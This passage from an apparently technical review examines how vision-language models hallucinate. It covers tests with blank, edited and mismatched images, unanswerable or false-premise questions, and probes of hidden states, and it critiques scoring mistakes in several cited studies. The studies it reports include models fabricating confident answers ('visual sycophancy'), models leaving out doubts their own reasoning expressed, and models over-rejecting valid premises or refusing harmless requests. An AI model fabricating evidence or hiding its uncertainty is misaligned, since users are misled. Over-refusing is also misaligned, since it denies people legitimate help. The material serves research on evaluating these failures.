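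An outside probe can read the layers before that point, after researchers train it on answers they have already marked as right or wrong. Hsu and colleagues fit their trained detectors on 53.3% of the images, use 13.3% for calibration and test on the rest. They keep all mentions from one image in the same group so that no detector is tested on an image used to fit or calibrate it. They also test scores that need no training on labels, such as a quantity computed from the model's activations by a fixed formula, though a person still chose the formula and the layer.

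Neither kind of detector is the model's own monitor. If a neuroscientist can tell from a brain scan that a subject is about to make a mistake, that does not show that the subject is self-aware. The subject's brain contains a trace of the error, but the neuroscientist is the one who can recognise it, having seen hundreds of labelled scans. Similarly, a probe with an M-ratio of 1.31 may read more evidence than the answer used, but the model itself may not be able to access that evidence.

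An M-ratio above 1 would mean more if it were measured from the model's stated confidence, because the information would have reached the part of the system that produces language, though too late to affect the answer. That part is the relevant one for a charge of dishonesty, although a model that states its doubts when asked is not really hiding them.

Training can move a monitor from one category to another. Park and colleagues rewarded models for accurately stating whether they could answer a question correctly, and the models improved at this, including on questions from other datasets. Those statements depend on labels as much as any probe does, but they are still the model's own in the sense used here, because the model produces them itself and reading them doesn't require access to its internals.

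## Behavioural tests with blank, degraded and unanswerable images

In a behavioural test, an evaluator changes the picture, asks the same question and checks whether the answer changes. This usually requires no access to the model's activations, so it works on commercial systems as well as open ones. If the answer stays the same after a change that should affect it, the answer did not depend on the part of the picture that was changed. A different answer shows that something in the picture mattered, but it may not be the thing the question was about.

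### Leaving the picture out

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, visual questions from 20 fields without attaching any image. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

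Many of these made-up answers were right. On six benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without the images. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat the large models and the radiologists on held-out questions. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a model used the images. Without images, GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it there was no image and asked it to guess than when it answered as if it had one.

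Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. A model in training receives a picture $V$ and a question $Q$ and has to predict the answer $A$. The best model that ignores the picture has a higher average loss than the best model overall, and the difference is exactly

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ignores } V} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A;V\mid Q)$$

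This difference is the information that the picture adds once the question is known. If the answer can nearly be predicted from the question alone, the difference is close to zero and training gives the model little reward for using the picture. The training data also contain no questions with a missing picture, so training never penalises the model's answers to such questions. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then answers about the kind of picture that usually comes with the question. They don't prove this step, but it would explain the made-up answers without assuming that the model is concealing anything.

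### Four outcomes for a black image

Hong and Quan's *To See or To Please*, whose probe could tell blank images from real ones, also tested how models answer when the image is blank. Nine open models each answered 1,000 questions about object presence, counting, spatial relations and more complex reasoning, once with the real image and once with a black one. The paper uses two scores to sort the resulting 9,000 model-question pairs.

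Latent Anomaly Detection (LAD) measures whether the black image registers. It uses a few fixed statements such as "The image is completely black." If $S(a)$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to statement $a$, then

$$\text{LAD} = \max_a\,\big[S(a \mid \text{black}, Q) - S(a \mid \text{real}, Q)\big]$$

A LAD above the cut-off of 1.5 means that the black image made at least one statement 4.5 times as likely per token. The Visual Necessity Score (VNS) measures how far the model's word probabilities move when the black image replaces the real one:

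$$\text{VNS} = D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{real}, Q)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid \text{black}, Q)\big)$$

In practice, it is an average over the 30% of word positions where the probabilities change most, with a cut-off of 1.0. Finally, a judge model classifies the reply to the black image as a refusal or a fabrication.

| Outcome | LAD | VNS | Reply to the black image | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
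| Not registered | low | – | either | 5.6% |
| Image ignored | high | low | either | 18.6% |
| Registered but fabricated | high | high | made-up answer | 28.1% |
| Refusal | high | high | refusal | 47.8% |

Hong and Quan call the registered-but-fabricated outcome "visual sycophancy", although nobody pressed the models for an answer. Its share depends heavily on the VNS cut-off: moving that between 0.5 and 2.0 gives anything from 35.8% to 14.7%. The plain rate of made-up answers doesn't depend on any cut-off. Averaged over the nine models, it was 46.6%. (The "image ignored" class includes 505 refusals, so the models refused more often than the table suggests.)

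The models behind this average differed greatly. Alibaba's two Qwen3-VL models were classed as refusing in 93% and 98% of pairs, while Pixtral-12B registered the black image and made up an answer in 72%.

| Model | Made-up answers, black image | Made-up answers, random noise | Registered but fabricated (black) | Named absent objects, unrelated photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 67.9% | 25.5% | 15.1% |
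| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.4% | 40.1% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 57.8% | 34.3% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 76.4% | – | 48.0% | – |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 52.3% | 71.8% | 54.2% |

Hong and Quan conclude that larger models of the same generation fabricate more often, but the evidence for this is weak. The registered-but-fabricated share was higher in the larger model for Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2, but in Qwen3-VL it was small at both sizes and lower in the larger model. The conclusion holds for Llama. In Qwen2.5-VL, the rate of made-up answers to a black image fell slightly with size, and the registered-but-fabricated share rose mainly because the larger model ignored the image less often. With noise instead of black, the larger Qwen2.5-VL made up far fewer answers than the smaller one. The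 large Qwen2.5-VL and Llama models also ran in a compressed 4-bit form, unlike their smaller versions. The evidence that fabrication nearly disappeared in Qwen3-VL is much stronger, since the result holds for both black and noise images. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training caused it, but they can't separate this from other differences between the generations.

LAD and VNS were poor predictors of whether a model's answer to the real image was right, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.56. Hong and Quan got somewhat better results when they used the scores to choose which questions a model should skip.

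### How the first scoring went wrong

Earlier versions of the paper put 75.9% of pairs in the registered-but-fabricated class and found no refusals at all. In those versions Hong and Quan had not read the replies for this step. They had compared the likelihood of the model's own reply with that of the best fixed refusal statement, and counted the pair as a fabrication if the reply won:

$$S(\text{own reply} \mid \text{black}, Q) - S(\text{best refusal statement} \mid \text{black}, Q) > 0$$

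They had assumed that any reply to a black image must be made up. But a model that always picks its most probable next word will almost always assign its own reply a higher probability than a sentence someone else wrote, whatever the reply says. The model's own reply had the higher probability in 6,827 of the 6,828 pairs that reached this stage, and 4,299 of those replies were refusals.

The error was visible in the data, since the test classed 98.9% of Qwen3-VL-32B's pairs as fabrications although the model made up an answer to 1.1% of the black images. The corrected version classifies the same replies by their content. In it, more accurate models had smaller registered-but-fabricated shares (a rank correlation of −0.65 across the nine models), whereas the earlier versions had reported a correlation of +0.60.

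The mistake is easy to repeat, because comparing likelihoods takes less work than reading replies. Comparing the likelihood a model assigns to its own words with the likelihood it assigns to someone else's mostly measures who wrote them. Before using such a score, researchers should test it on replies that people have labelled, including some refusals, and check that it can give either result.

### Black images, wrong images and absent objects

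A model that refuses a request accompanied by a blank image hasn't always noticed that the image is blank. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, on harmless and harmful requests. Adding a blank image made the model refuse more in 10 of 22 settings and less in 7. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 40.0% of the harmless requests without an image and 74.1% with a blank one. An ordinary photograph had nearly the same effect in most settings, so the presence of an image seems to matter more than whether it is blank. This is a serious problem for tests that count refusals that give no reason, but a minor one for Hong and Quan's results, because human annotators found that 96% of a small sample of those refusals mentioned a problem with the image.

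Detecting that an image is missing is also much easier than perceiving that a particular object is absent. A black image differs from a photograph everywhere, while a kitchen without a kettle differs from the same kitchen with one in only a few patches, and the rest of the room still makes a kettle likely. Using a black image also changes the correct answer, since "no" is a true answer to "Is there a lamp?" when the picture is black. A high LAD for the LLaVA model in the opening example would therefore not show whether the model had evidence about the lamp in the 39 photographs.

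Wrong pictures are a harder test than blank ones. Qwen3-VL almost never made up an answer to a black image, but when Hong and Quan showed it an unrelated photograph, it asserted objects mentioned only in the question 12% to 14% of the time. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models to decline when the picture was black, came from another field, or was of the right kind but the wrong one, such as another patient's X-ray. Across all three cases, the share of made-up answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. It reached zero for black images, but most of the remaining failures involved wrong pictures of the right kind, so a model can pass the blank-image test and still describe the wrong patient's X-ray. In four runs on one model, the training also led it to decline to answer for about 3.5% to 25% of valid pictures.

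### Removing only the object

Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, come closer to testing absent objects. They took POPE pictures that contained the object in the question and removed it by blacking out its exact shape, blacking out the rectangle around it, or having an image generator replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers.

| Model | Original | Outline blacked out | Rectangle blacked out | Object replaced |
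|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 90% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99% | 94% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93% | 75% | 44% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96% | 83% | 59% | 50% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97% | 87% | 71% | 63% |

The outline figures overstate the problem, because a black silhouette of a dog still has the shape of a dog, which makes "yes" a sensible guess. Replacement is the fairest of the three, provided the generator left no trace of the original. The models still answered "yes" to between 27% and 63% of those pictures, and the rest of the scene probably explains many of these answers.

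Lan and colleagues also recorded the margin $\Delta = \log p(\text{yes}) - \log p(\text{no})$, a logarithmic form of the token-probability score $D$ from the previous section. Removing the object lowered the margin in every condition, but it mostly stayed above zero, meaning "yes" remained more likely than "no". A test that records only the answers would miss these drops. With no image at all, the margin was close to zero.

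Offering the models an "unknown" option helped little. LLaVA never chose it. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of pictures with heavy noise, but for only 5% of pictures that were three-quarters black, and never when there was no picture. A model that tracked its lack of evidence would have chosen it most often when there was no picture.

### Questions the picture cannot settle

Researchers can also leave the image intact and ask a question that it cannot settle, so that the honest reply is to decline. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues) put 12,158 such questions to 28 models, which declined 21.3% of the time on average. The rate is low partly because the benchmark kept only questions that at least three out of five strong models had tried to answer. A third of the questions are also subjective or philosophical. One example is whether a photograph of elephants evokes the interconnectedness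 of living beings, and answering that does not seem dishonest.

Size explained little of the variation in how often models declined to answer. Llama-3.2-90B declined most often (55.3%) and QVQ-72B, which is similar in size, least often (7.4%). When Zhu and colleagues added noise to the pictures, the five models they tested declined 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points less often, although the noisy pictures supported even fewer answers. The researchers suggest that the models could still make out parts of the scene and became overconfident.

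MoHoBench has no matching set of answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would get a perfect score for honesty. After training on examples of honest replies, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 98.9% of the questions, up from 28.9%, while the rating of its stated reasons fell from 7.0 to 3.1 out of 10. Its accuracy on a general benchmark barely changed, so it was still answering questions there. But the refusal rate alone cannot show whether the model had become better at recognising unanswerable questions or just more willing to decline open-ended ones.

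Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026), in *TRAPSBench*, solve this with 1,404 matched pairs of simulated physics videos and questions. One member of each pair shows the outcome. In the other, a wall hides it, the video stops before the dice come to rest, or the question itself is faulty. Their score is

$$\text{PECS} = \text{accuracy} \times \max(0,\ \text{declined}_{\text{unanswerable}} - \text{declined}_{\text{answerable}})$$

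which is zero for a model that always declines and for one that never does. The best of 16 models under a plain prompt was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 0.292. It got 63% of the answerable questions right, declined 49% of the unanswerable ones and wrongly declined 1.5% of the answerable ones.

Telling the models that they could say "I don't know" made them decline unanswerable questions much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 30% to 83%, while its wrong refusals rose only from 1.5% to 4.2%. If correct refusals count as hits and wrong refusals as false alarms, its $d'$ rose from about 1.6 to 2.7, so the model became better at separating unanswerable questions from answerable ones as well as more likely to decline. For Gemma 4 E4B, correct refusals rose from 43% to 76% and wrong refusals from 2.8% to 25.6%. Its $d'$ fell from about 1.7 to 1.4, so it mostly just became more likely to decline.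 These $d'$ values are rough because the rates pool several kinds of question. Many models had probably taken the plain prompt as a request for their best guess.

The models were worse at detecting missing visual evidence than faults in the question. In scenes with unpredictable outcomes, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 55% of the faulty questions, many of which had faults it could have detected from the wording, but only 6.5% of the valid questions about videos that ended too early to show the answer.

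Pramono and colleagues also examined about 100 confident answers to unanswerable questions from each of six models, along with any written reasoning behind them. Of the answers with written reasoning, 17% to 24% left out doubt that the reasoning had expressed. This is the closest any of these behavioural tests comes to showing a model contradicting its own assessment. The models far more often described things that were not in the video (87% to 99% of the confident answers, depending on the model).

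### Pressing for an answer

*LLM-as-Judge Framework for Evaluating Tone-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether pressing a model for an answer makes it fabricate one. Its benchmark, Ghost-100, has 800 generated pictures in which a name or a time is unreadable or an expected object is missing. Nine open models answered a question about each picture at five levels of pressure. Averaged over the levels, the rate of unsupported answers ran from 2% for Gemma-4-E4B to 52% for DeepSeek-VL-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate rose from 23% at the mildest level to 42% at the strongest. Rates did not always rise with pressure; Gemma-4-E4B's peaked at the middle level and was near zero at the strongest.

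The prompts in Jiang and colleagues' test vary the task as well as the tone, although they describe tone as the only thing that varies. For unreadable names, the mildest prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, and the others ask for the name itself. For missing objects, the strongest prompt tells the model to answer PRESENT unless it is completely certain that the object is absent. A model that complies is lowering its criterion as instructed. The object is always missing in this part of the test, so nobody can calculate $d'$ to see whether it changed as well.

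### Weighing the picture against the words

A prompt can also contain evidence that conflicts with the picture. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) describes tests in which researchers inserted a false statement into a model's reasoning and counted how often the model corrected it. On questions about everyday scenes, nine out of ten models corrected it significantly more often when given a written description instead of the picture. The average gain was 35.5 percentage points, and Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate rose from 40% to 95%.

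Results like this suggest that models trust words over pictures. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, point out that a model may follow the text because it gives text more weight or because the text supplies stronger evidence. To separate the two, they gave four open models a passage and a picture that supported different answers, then blurred the picture and replaced words in the passage independently. They also measured each model's preference with only the question, with only the passage and with only the picture. If $\pi_0$ is the log-odds in favour of the passage's answer given only the question, and $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the shifts that the text and the picture each produce alone, their model of the combined preference is

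$$s = \pi_0 + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V$$

They fitted the two weights on cases where at most one source was degraded and used them to predict cases where both were. The equation explained 80% to 86% of the variance for three models and 69% for Gemma 3. The weights also carried over almost unchanged to other kinds of damage, such as blacked-out regions. A rule that follows the more confident source did clearly worse.

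On real-world scenes, Qwen3.5-4B leaned towards the text even though it gave the text only 0.675 times the weight of the picture. The text stated its answer outright, while the model had to work out the picture's answer, and the text supplied 2.88 times as much evidence as the picture. The text's contribution was therefore $0.675 \times 2.88 \approx 1.94$ times that of the picture.

This describes prior override quantitatively. The model answers against the picture whenever its expectation and the text together outweigh what the picture contributes, and this can happen when it combines its evidence in a fairly orderly way. But Barua and colleagues varied the evidence and not the expectation, so they have not tested the rule on a model that expects a fork beside the broccoli.

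The equation also describes only the models' preferences, which many different internal processes could produce. Suppose a model still says "yes" after someone has removed the lamp from a picture. The vision encoder may have failed to capture the change, or the evidence may have reached the language model but had no effect, or it may have lowered the probability of "yes" by too little to change the answer. The reply is the same in each case. Hong and Quan's annotators ran into this problem with the registered-but-fabricated replies. Of the 25 on which they agreed, 20 gave a direct answer with no sign that the picture had been black. Researchers have to examine a model's hidden states to find out whether it missed the evidence or failed to use it.

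## Decoding tests: what can be read from hidden states when the answer is wrong

A decoding test checks whether a model's hidden states distinguish between cases where it gives the same answer. A probe can easily score high for the wrong reason, because it will use anything that correlates with the labels, including the wording of the questions. The choice of control therefore matters as much as the probe's accuracy.

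### False premises about films

Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Senses Wide Shut*, tested models that take in video and sound as well as text. They collected 500 film clips, each one to five minutes long. For each clip, a language model wrote one question about something visible and one about something audible, then made a second version of each with one false detail in its premise. For example, one true version mentions a younger man in a maroon polo shirt and asks what colour dress the woman in the doorway is wearing. The false version, used with the same clip, changes only the shirt's colour, to blue. The researchers checked all 2,000 questions against the clips.

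Each question has four ordinary answers and two objections, one stating that the visual detail in the question is incorrect and the other that the audio detail is. Seven of the eight open models chose the right objection for at most 16.2% of the false visual premises and 6.6% of the false audio ones. These seven correctly answered 57% to 75% of the visual questions with true premises, so they could follow the clips to some extent. Trimming each clip to the few seconds that held the evidence changed the rate at which they rejected false visual premises by less than five percentage points.

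These failures are milder than hallucinations in one respect. The woman's dress is red whatever the man is wearing, so a model that picks "red" answers correctly but leaves a false premise unchallenged. Nguyen and colleagues also asked the models directly whether the description was accurate, so that accepting a false premise was itself a wrong answer. Averaged over true and false visual premises, the eight open models were right only 50% to 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When the prompt also requested a short explanation, Qwen2.5-Omni went from rejecting 6% of the false visual premises to rejecting 92%. But its rejections of true ones also rose, from 5% to 82%, so the request mostly lowered its threshold for rejecting any premise.

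### What the probes found

For each open model, the researchers trained a linear probe at every layer on the hidden state at the last position of the prompt, and reported the best layer's result. They never tested a probe on a clip it had trained on. In six of the eight models, the best probe distinguished false visual premises from true ones with 83% to 86% accuracy.

This comparison was easier than it sounds because the true premises included those from the questions about sound, so there were twice as many true premises as false ones. A probe that always answered "true" would have scored 66.7%, and one that only recognised questions about sound could have classified half of the true premises correctly. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a matched comparison with equal numbers of true and false premises of the same kind, where guessing gives 50%. For vision, the probes scored 79% to 83% in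 every model except Baichuan-Omni-1.5.

| Model | Correct answers, true visual premise | False visual premises rejected | False audio premises rejected | Matched probe, vision | Vision, text removed | Audio, text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLA | 71.0% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 82.8% | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| OmniVinci | 75.4% | 6.6% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 78.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 64.4% | 16.0% | 0.6% | 79.4% | 77.7% | 67.0% |
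| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 56.6% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 81.2% | 78.7% | 69.5% |
| Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni | 74.8% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 76.7% | 65.6% |
| Video-SALMONN-2 | 69.8% | 16.2% | 0.0% | 82.5% | 80.7% | 65.8% |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 66.0% | 13.8% | 0.6% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 40.6% | 72.8% | 23.6% | 83.4% | 79.8% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 94.0% | 48.6% | – | – | – |

The last two columns give the probes' accuracy after a further control, which deals with the wording of the questions.

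### What the wording gives away

Sometimes a reader can suspect from the text alone which premise is false. For example, one clip contains synthesised electronic music that recalls the video games of the late 1980s. In the false version, the same music recalls a 1950s jazz club.

To test how well such clues work by themselves, Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on the questions alone. One used only word counts, weighted by how rare each word is, and reached 73.4% for vision and 71.4% for audio. Another used sentence embeddings, vectors that summarise a sentence's meaning, and reached 66.8% and 57.3%. The word-count classifier did better than any of the eight models did when asked directly, although it had the advantage of labelled examples. For hallucination detection, *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses even simpler text controls, the prompt's length and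 average word vector.

The researchers then removed from the hidden states whatever predicted the text. They fitted a regression that predicts a question's sentence embedding from the hidden state $h$. If the columns of $V_k$ are the directions in the hidden state that this regression uses, the cleaned state is

$$h_{\text{res}} = h - V_k V_k^\top h$$

A new probe trained on $h_{\text{res}}$ cannot use those directions. Excluding Baichuan, its accuracy for vision was 77% to 81%, 3 to 7 points above the word-count baseline. For audio it was 65% to 70%, below the baseline in all seven models. The visual result therefore holds under this control, but the audio probes may have detected only what the wording already reveals. The comparison between vision and audio is also uneven, because the audio premises tend to be more abstract (a style of music instead of a colour) and may be harder to check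 against the clip.

The visual margin may still come partly from the question text. The regression removed only the sentence embeddings, the weaker of the two text controls, so clues from individual words may remain in the cleaned states. A large language model can also detect an odd combination of details that word counts miss. Nguyen and colleagues say a text classifier that reads the whole question in context would be a stronger control, but they leave it to future work. A simple version of this control would be to probe the same models with the film removed. If the probes still reached 80%, the signal would not depend on the film.

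The probes also don't show that a model has found the particular detail that is wrong. The signal could reflect only that the question is implausible overall. To rule this out, the researchers suggest changing a detail other than the target and checking that the probe's score stays the same.

### A perfect score in the wrong place

Baichuan's probe was almost always right, and its audio accuracy of 100% was far above anything else in the study. It performed best at layer 2, while the best layer in the other models was the 14th or later. Layer 2 is very early for a model to have compared a sentence with several minutes of film. If Baichuan had made that comparison perfectly, it would also be strange that it rejected only 13.8% of the false visual premises.

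Nguyen and colleagues attribute Baichuan's score to raw outputs of the video and audio encoders, which they consider trivially separable. This can't be the whole explanation, because both versions of a question come with the same clip, so the encoder outputs should be the same. A difference in how the code prepared the two sets of inputs for this model seems more likely. The researchers sensibly leave Baichuan out of several of their averages. But removing text features did not lower its score at all, so that control does not catch every artefact.

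### Models that object too often

Qwen3-Omni and Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected most of the false visual premises, but also many true ones. Nguyen and colleagues call this over-rejection and conclude that such models are more cautious but no better grounded in the film.

This is largely true of Qwen3-Omni. When the researchers shuffled the six options, its rejection rate for false visual premises fell from 72.8% to 43.5%, so the original rate depended heavily on where the objections appeared in the list. When asked directly, the model rejected 58% of the false visual premises and 37% of the true ones, a $d'$ of about 0.5.

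The conclusion underrates Gemini. It chose the visual objection for 94% of the false visual premises. It answered 50.2% of the questions with true premises correctly, so it objected to at most 49.8% of them. Its $d'$ for visual premises is therefore at least 1.5. Gemini has a low criterion for objecting, but it also tells true premises from false ones much better than the open models do. For audio, the same calculation gives a lower limit close to zero, so we can't tell whether Gemini distinguishes true premises from false ones there.

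### How much of the signal reaches the output

In the six models with ordinary probe results and a low rejection rate, a probe for both kinds of premise together scored 70–72% at its best layer and 63–66% at the last. The signal still affects the answer slightly. Among the seven models that rarely objected, the correct objection was the second choice for 23.0% of the false premises and 15.2% of the matching true ones, compared with 16.7% expected from a random ranking.

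The logit lens shows no sign that these models favored the correct objection in an intermediate layer and then gave a different answer. In four of them, the correct objection to a false visual premise had an average probability of only 0.12 to 0.21 in the layer where it was highest, which is not far above the rate at which they chose it. In the other three, the lens gave almost no probability to the right answer even on questions with true premises, most of which those models answered correctly, so it evidently can't decode their intermediate layers.

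A trained probe can therefore detect the signal, but this does not mean the model is partway to rejecting its answer. Nguyen and colleagues also used a probe to correct the models' outputs, which belongs in the discussion of trials of use.

### Does the vision encoder notice a missing object?

In *NoLan*, Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested object hallucination itself, rather than false premises, and looked at the vision encoder, before the language model has any influence. They took the random-object POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5 had answered wrongly. Its vision encoder, CLIP, has a companion text encoder, so they could judge whether the object was present by measuring how similar each picture was to the phrase "A photo of a [object]". CLIP was right in 83.0% of these cases, and they concluded that it can detect object presence even where the full model hallucinates.

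The other scores they report undermine this conclusion. CLIP's precision $P$ was 83.7% and its recall $R$ was 98.3%. If $p$ is the share of these questions in which the object was really there, its error rate is

$$1 - \text{accuracy} = p\left[(1-R) + R\left(\tfrac{1}{P}-1\right)\right]$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.82. Most of LLaVA's errors were therefore not hallucinations at all but objects in the picture that it had denied. LLaVA's own precision and recall on these questions imply nearly the same mixture. Someone who answered "present" every time would have been right in 82% of the cases, one point less than CLIP. Among the objects that were truly absent, CLIP recognised the absence only about 15% of the time.

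CLIP's similarity scores may still contain some information about absence. These rates correspond to a $d'$ of roughly 1.1, with a cut-off that classifies almost every object as present. A stricter cut-off would have caught more of the missing objects. The estimate is rough because it is based on fewer than a hundred absent objects. Results are worse for smaller things. Luo and colleagues gave three object detectors the name of the part they had removed from each photograph, and the detectors' scores separated edited photographs from originals with an AUROC of at most 0.64.

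Ren and colleagues also compared LLaVA's answer probabilities with its probabilities when given only the text. The two were closer when LLaVA was wrong (a KL divergence of 0.46) than when it was right (1.20), which they take as evidence that expectations from language had taken over. But with only the text, LLaVA said yes to about 48% of the questions and was right 47.6% of the time, so the text created little expectation of either answer. The wrong answers may simply be cases where yes and no were about equally likely.

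### Reading the lamp

The lamp experiment is a more direct attempt to read the missing object, using the Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens. Averaging over many inputs, the lens estimates which words would become more likely, immediately or later in the answer, if a layer's state moved slightly in a given direction. The experimenter applied it to LLaVA-1.5's image tokens and checked how high each object's name ranked among the 32,000 words in the vocabulary.

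| Object | Median rank, Jacobian lens | Median rank, logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture | 16 | about 11 |
| Absent, named in the question | 111 | 282 |
| Absent, not named | 430 | 3,142 |

The last row is the control. Naming an object in the question makes its word easier to read at the image tokens even if the object is absent, but the word is still much harder to read than the words for objects that are in the picture. The plain logit lens gives the same order, so the result doesn't depend on the newer method.

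The experimenter also measured how strongly each layer favoured "yes" over "no" at the answer position. This preference began to grow around layer 13, peaked around layer 20, and looked almost the same for present and absent objects. The difference between present and absent objects at the image tokens had hardly any visible effect on the answer.

When given a choice of two objects, LLaVA named the right one in 75 of 78 trials (96%). This kind of test, called a forced-choice task in psychophysics, largely avoids the problem of the criterion because the observer only has to compare two amounts of evidence. On the usual assumptions, $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(0.96) \approx 2.5$, so LLaVA could distinguish these objects well.

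The lens decoded the strength of a word, and a weak score for "lamp" is not a representation of the lamp's absence. The model can also get the forced choice right without representing absence, as long as it represents the dog more strongly than the lamp. Ranks depend on the word as well as the picture, because some words score high whatever the picture shows. The study covers one old model, 13 kinds of object and 39 images, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other models.

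### Does the probe add anything to the model's own doubts?

A model's hidden states might predict a hallucination only because they contain the same doubt that the model would express if asked. *CLOSE* (2026) controls for this by asking the model whether each object it mentioned is really there, then comparing only mentions with similar probabilities of "yes". Within these groups, the probability alone separated hallucinations from real objects with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.77. Adding the hidden state at the first token of each mentioned object raised this to 0.65 to 0.86.

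The hidden states therefore contain more evidence about the error than the model's own "yes" does. This evidence was easiest to read about halfway through the layers, as in the film study. But the detector learned from four signals, including how unusual the hidden state was and how confident the model was in its choice of word. It estimates the risk that a mention is wrong, which may have little to do with the missing object itself.

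### Looking in the right place

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured attention instead of training a probe. They used questions for which people had drawn a box around the relevant part of the picture, such as a line of text on a receipt. For each layer, they compared how much attention image tokens inside and outside the box received. In the deeper layers, the tokens inside the box received much more, even when the model's answer was wrong.

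Attention averaged over the later half of the layers distinguished the boxed tokens from the others with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.80 in six models. Liu and colleagues infer that the models had perceived the evidence but failed to use it.

The inference goes too far, because attention shows where a model takes information from but not what information it takes. A person can look at a blurred number on a receipt and still misread it. Many of the questions were about reading small text, where this error is likely. The result does show that these wrong answers don't generally come from looking in the wrong place. It has little bearing on hallucinated objects, because a lamp that isn't in the image has no region to draw a box around.

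### Answers that would be the same without the picture

*Mirage Probes* instead looks for whether an answer given with an image depended on that image. The researchers ran each question with and without the image. They labelled the answer a "mirage" if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and genuine if, without the image, the model said it couldn't tell. They then trained probes on the run with the image.

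The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times. Rewording sometimes changed a question's label, so as a control they could pair a mirage with a genuine answer to the same question about the same picture. On these pairs, a linear probe on the hidden states was 65% to 75% accurate for Ovis2.5-2B and 57% to 72% for Qwen3-VL-32B, depending on the benchmark. A simple classifier that used only the text of the answers was always 1 to 13 points less accurate.

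The result reversed on the larger sets of unpaired examples, where the text classifier beat the linear probe for both models on every benchmark, with accuracies of 67% to 82%. If the researchers had reported only those examples and no text control, a probe accuracy of 73% would have seemed to reveal something about the model's inner workings.

The highest scores, up to 98%, came from probes on the difference between hidden states from runs with and without the image. These scores are close to circular because the label depends on whether the two runs produced similar words or one of them ended in a refusal, and the hidden states came largely from those same words.

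*Mirage Probes* reports no mirage signal in the vision encoder, as one would expect, because the encoder processes the same picture however the question is phrased. The probes decoded a tendency to answer without the picture, which can accompany either a true or a false answer. The paper describes its central claim as correlational.

### Has the model represented it, or has the probe worked it out?

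An objection to all trained probes is that a classifier with enough labelled examples may combine the hidden state's information about the input into something the model never represents. In the film study, the hidden state might contain the colour of the shirt and the colour named in the question, while only the probe compares them.

The usual reply is that a linear probe is too simple to do this, and for the shirt one can prove it. Suppose the state holds the two colours as separate features. The probe adds a weight $f$ for the colour in the film to a weight $q$ for the colour in the question and compares the sum with a threshold $t$. With maroon ($m$) and blue ($b$), it has to satisfy

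$$f_m+q_m>t,\quad f_b+q_b>t,\quad f_m+q_b<t,\quad f_b+q_m<t$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $f_m+f_b+q_m+q_b>2t$. Adding the last two gives the opposite inequality, so no such weights exist. If a linear probe can separate agreement from disagreement in general, the network must already have computed at least part of the comparison.

However, even an untrained network can mix its inputs in complicated ways, and some of those mixtures may contain the comparison by accident. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) therefore retrains its probes on a language model with random weights. If the probes still succeed, their success is little evidence of what the model learned in training. The paper also uses probes that count shapes to compare vision-language models with the text-only models they came from. The probes did about equally well on both, so a probe can succeed on a vision-language model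 without detecting anything the model learned from images. The proof also doesn't help if the wording alone gives the false premise away, because the probe can then succeed without the comparison.

Another reply is to use a method that isn't trained on labels, as the lamp experiment did. The logit lens is one such method. It cannot learn a new rule from examples, but it can miss information that the model holds in another form, as it probably did in three of the film models.

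Researchers can also test a probe on data from a different source. *VIB-Probe* (2026) reports that an ordinary hidden-state probe's performance on the M-HalDetect dataset fell by 32.4% under such a change. This suggests that the probe had partly learned the peculiarities of its training data. A probe that does transfer is more likely to have learned a general signal, though that signal could still reflect only difficulty. Only interventions on the hidden states can test whether the model's answer depends on the signal.

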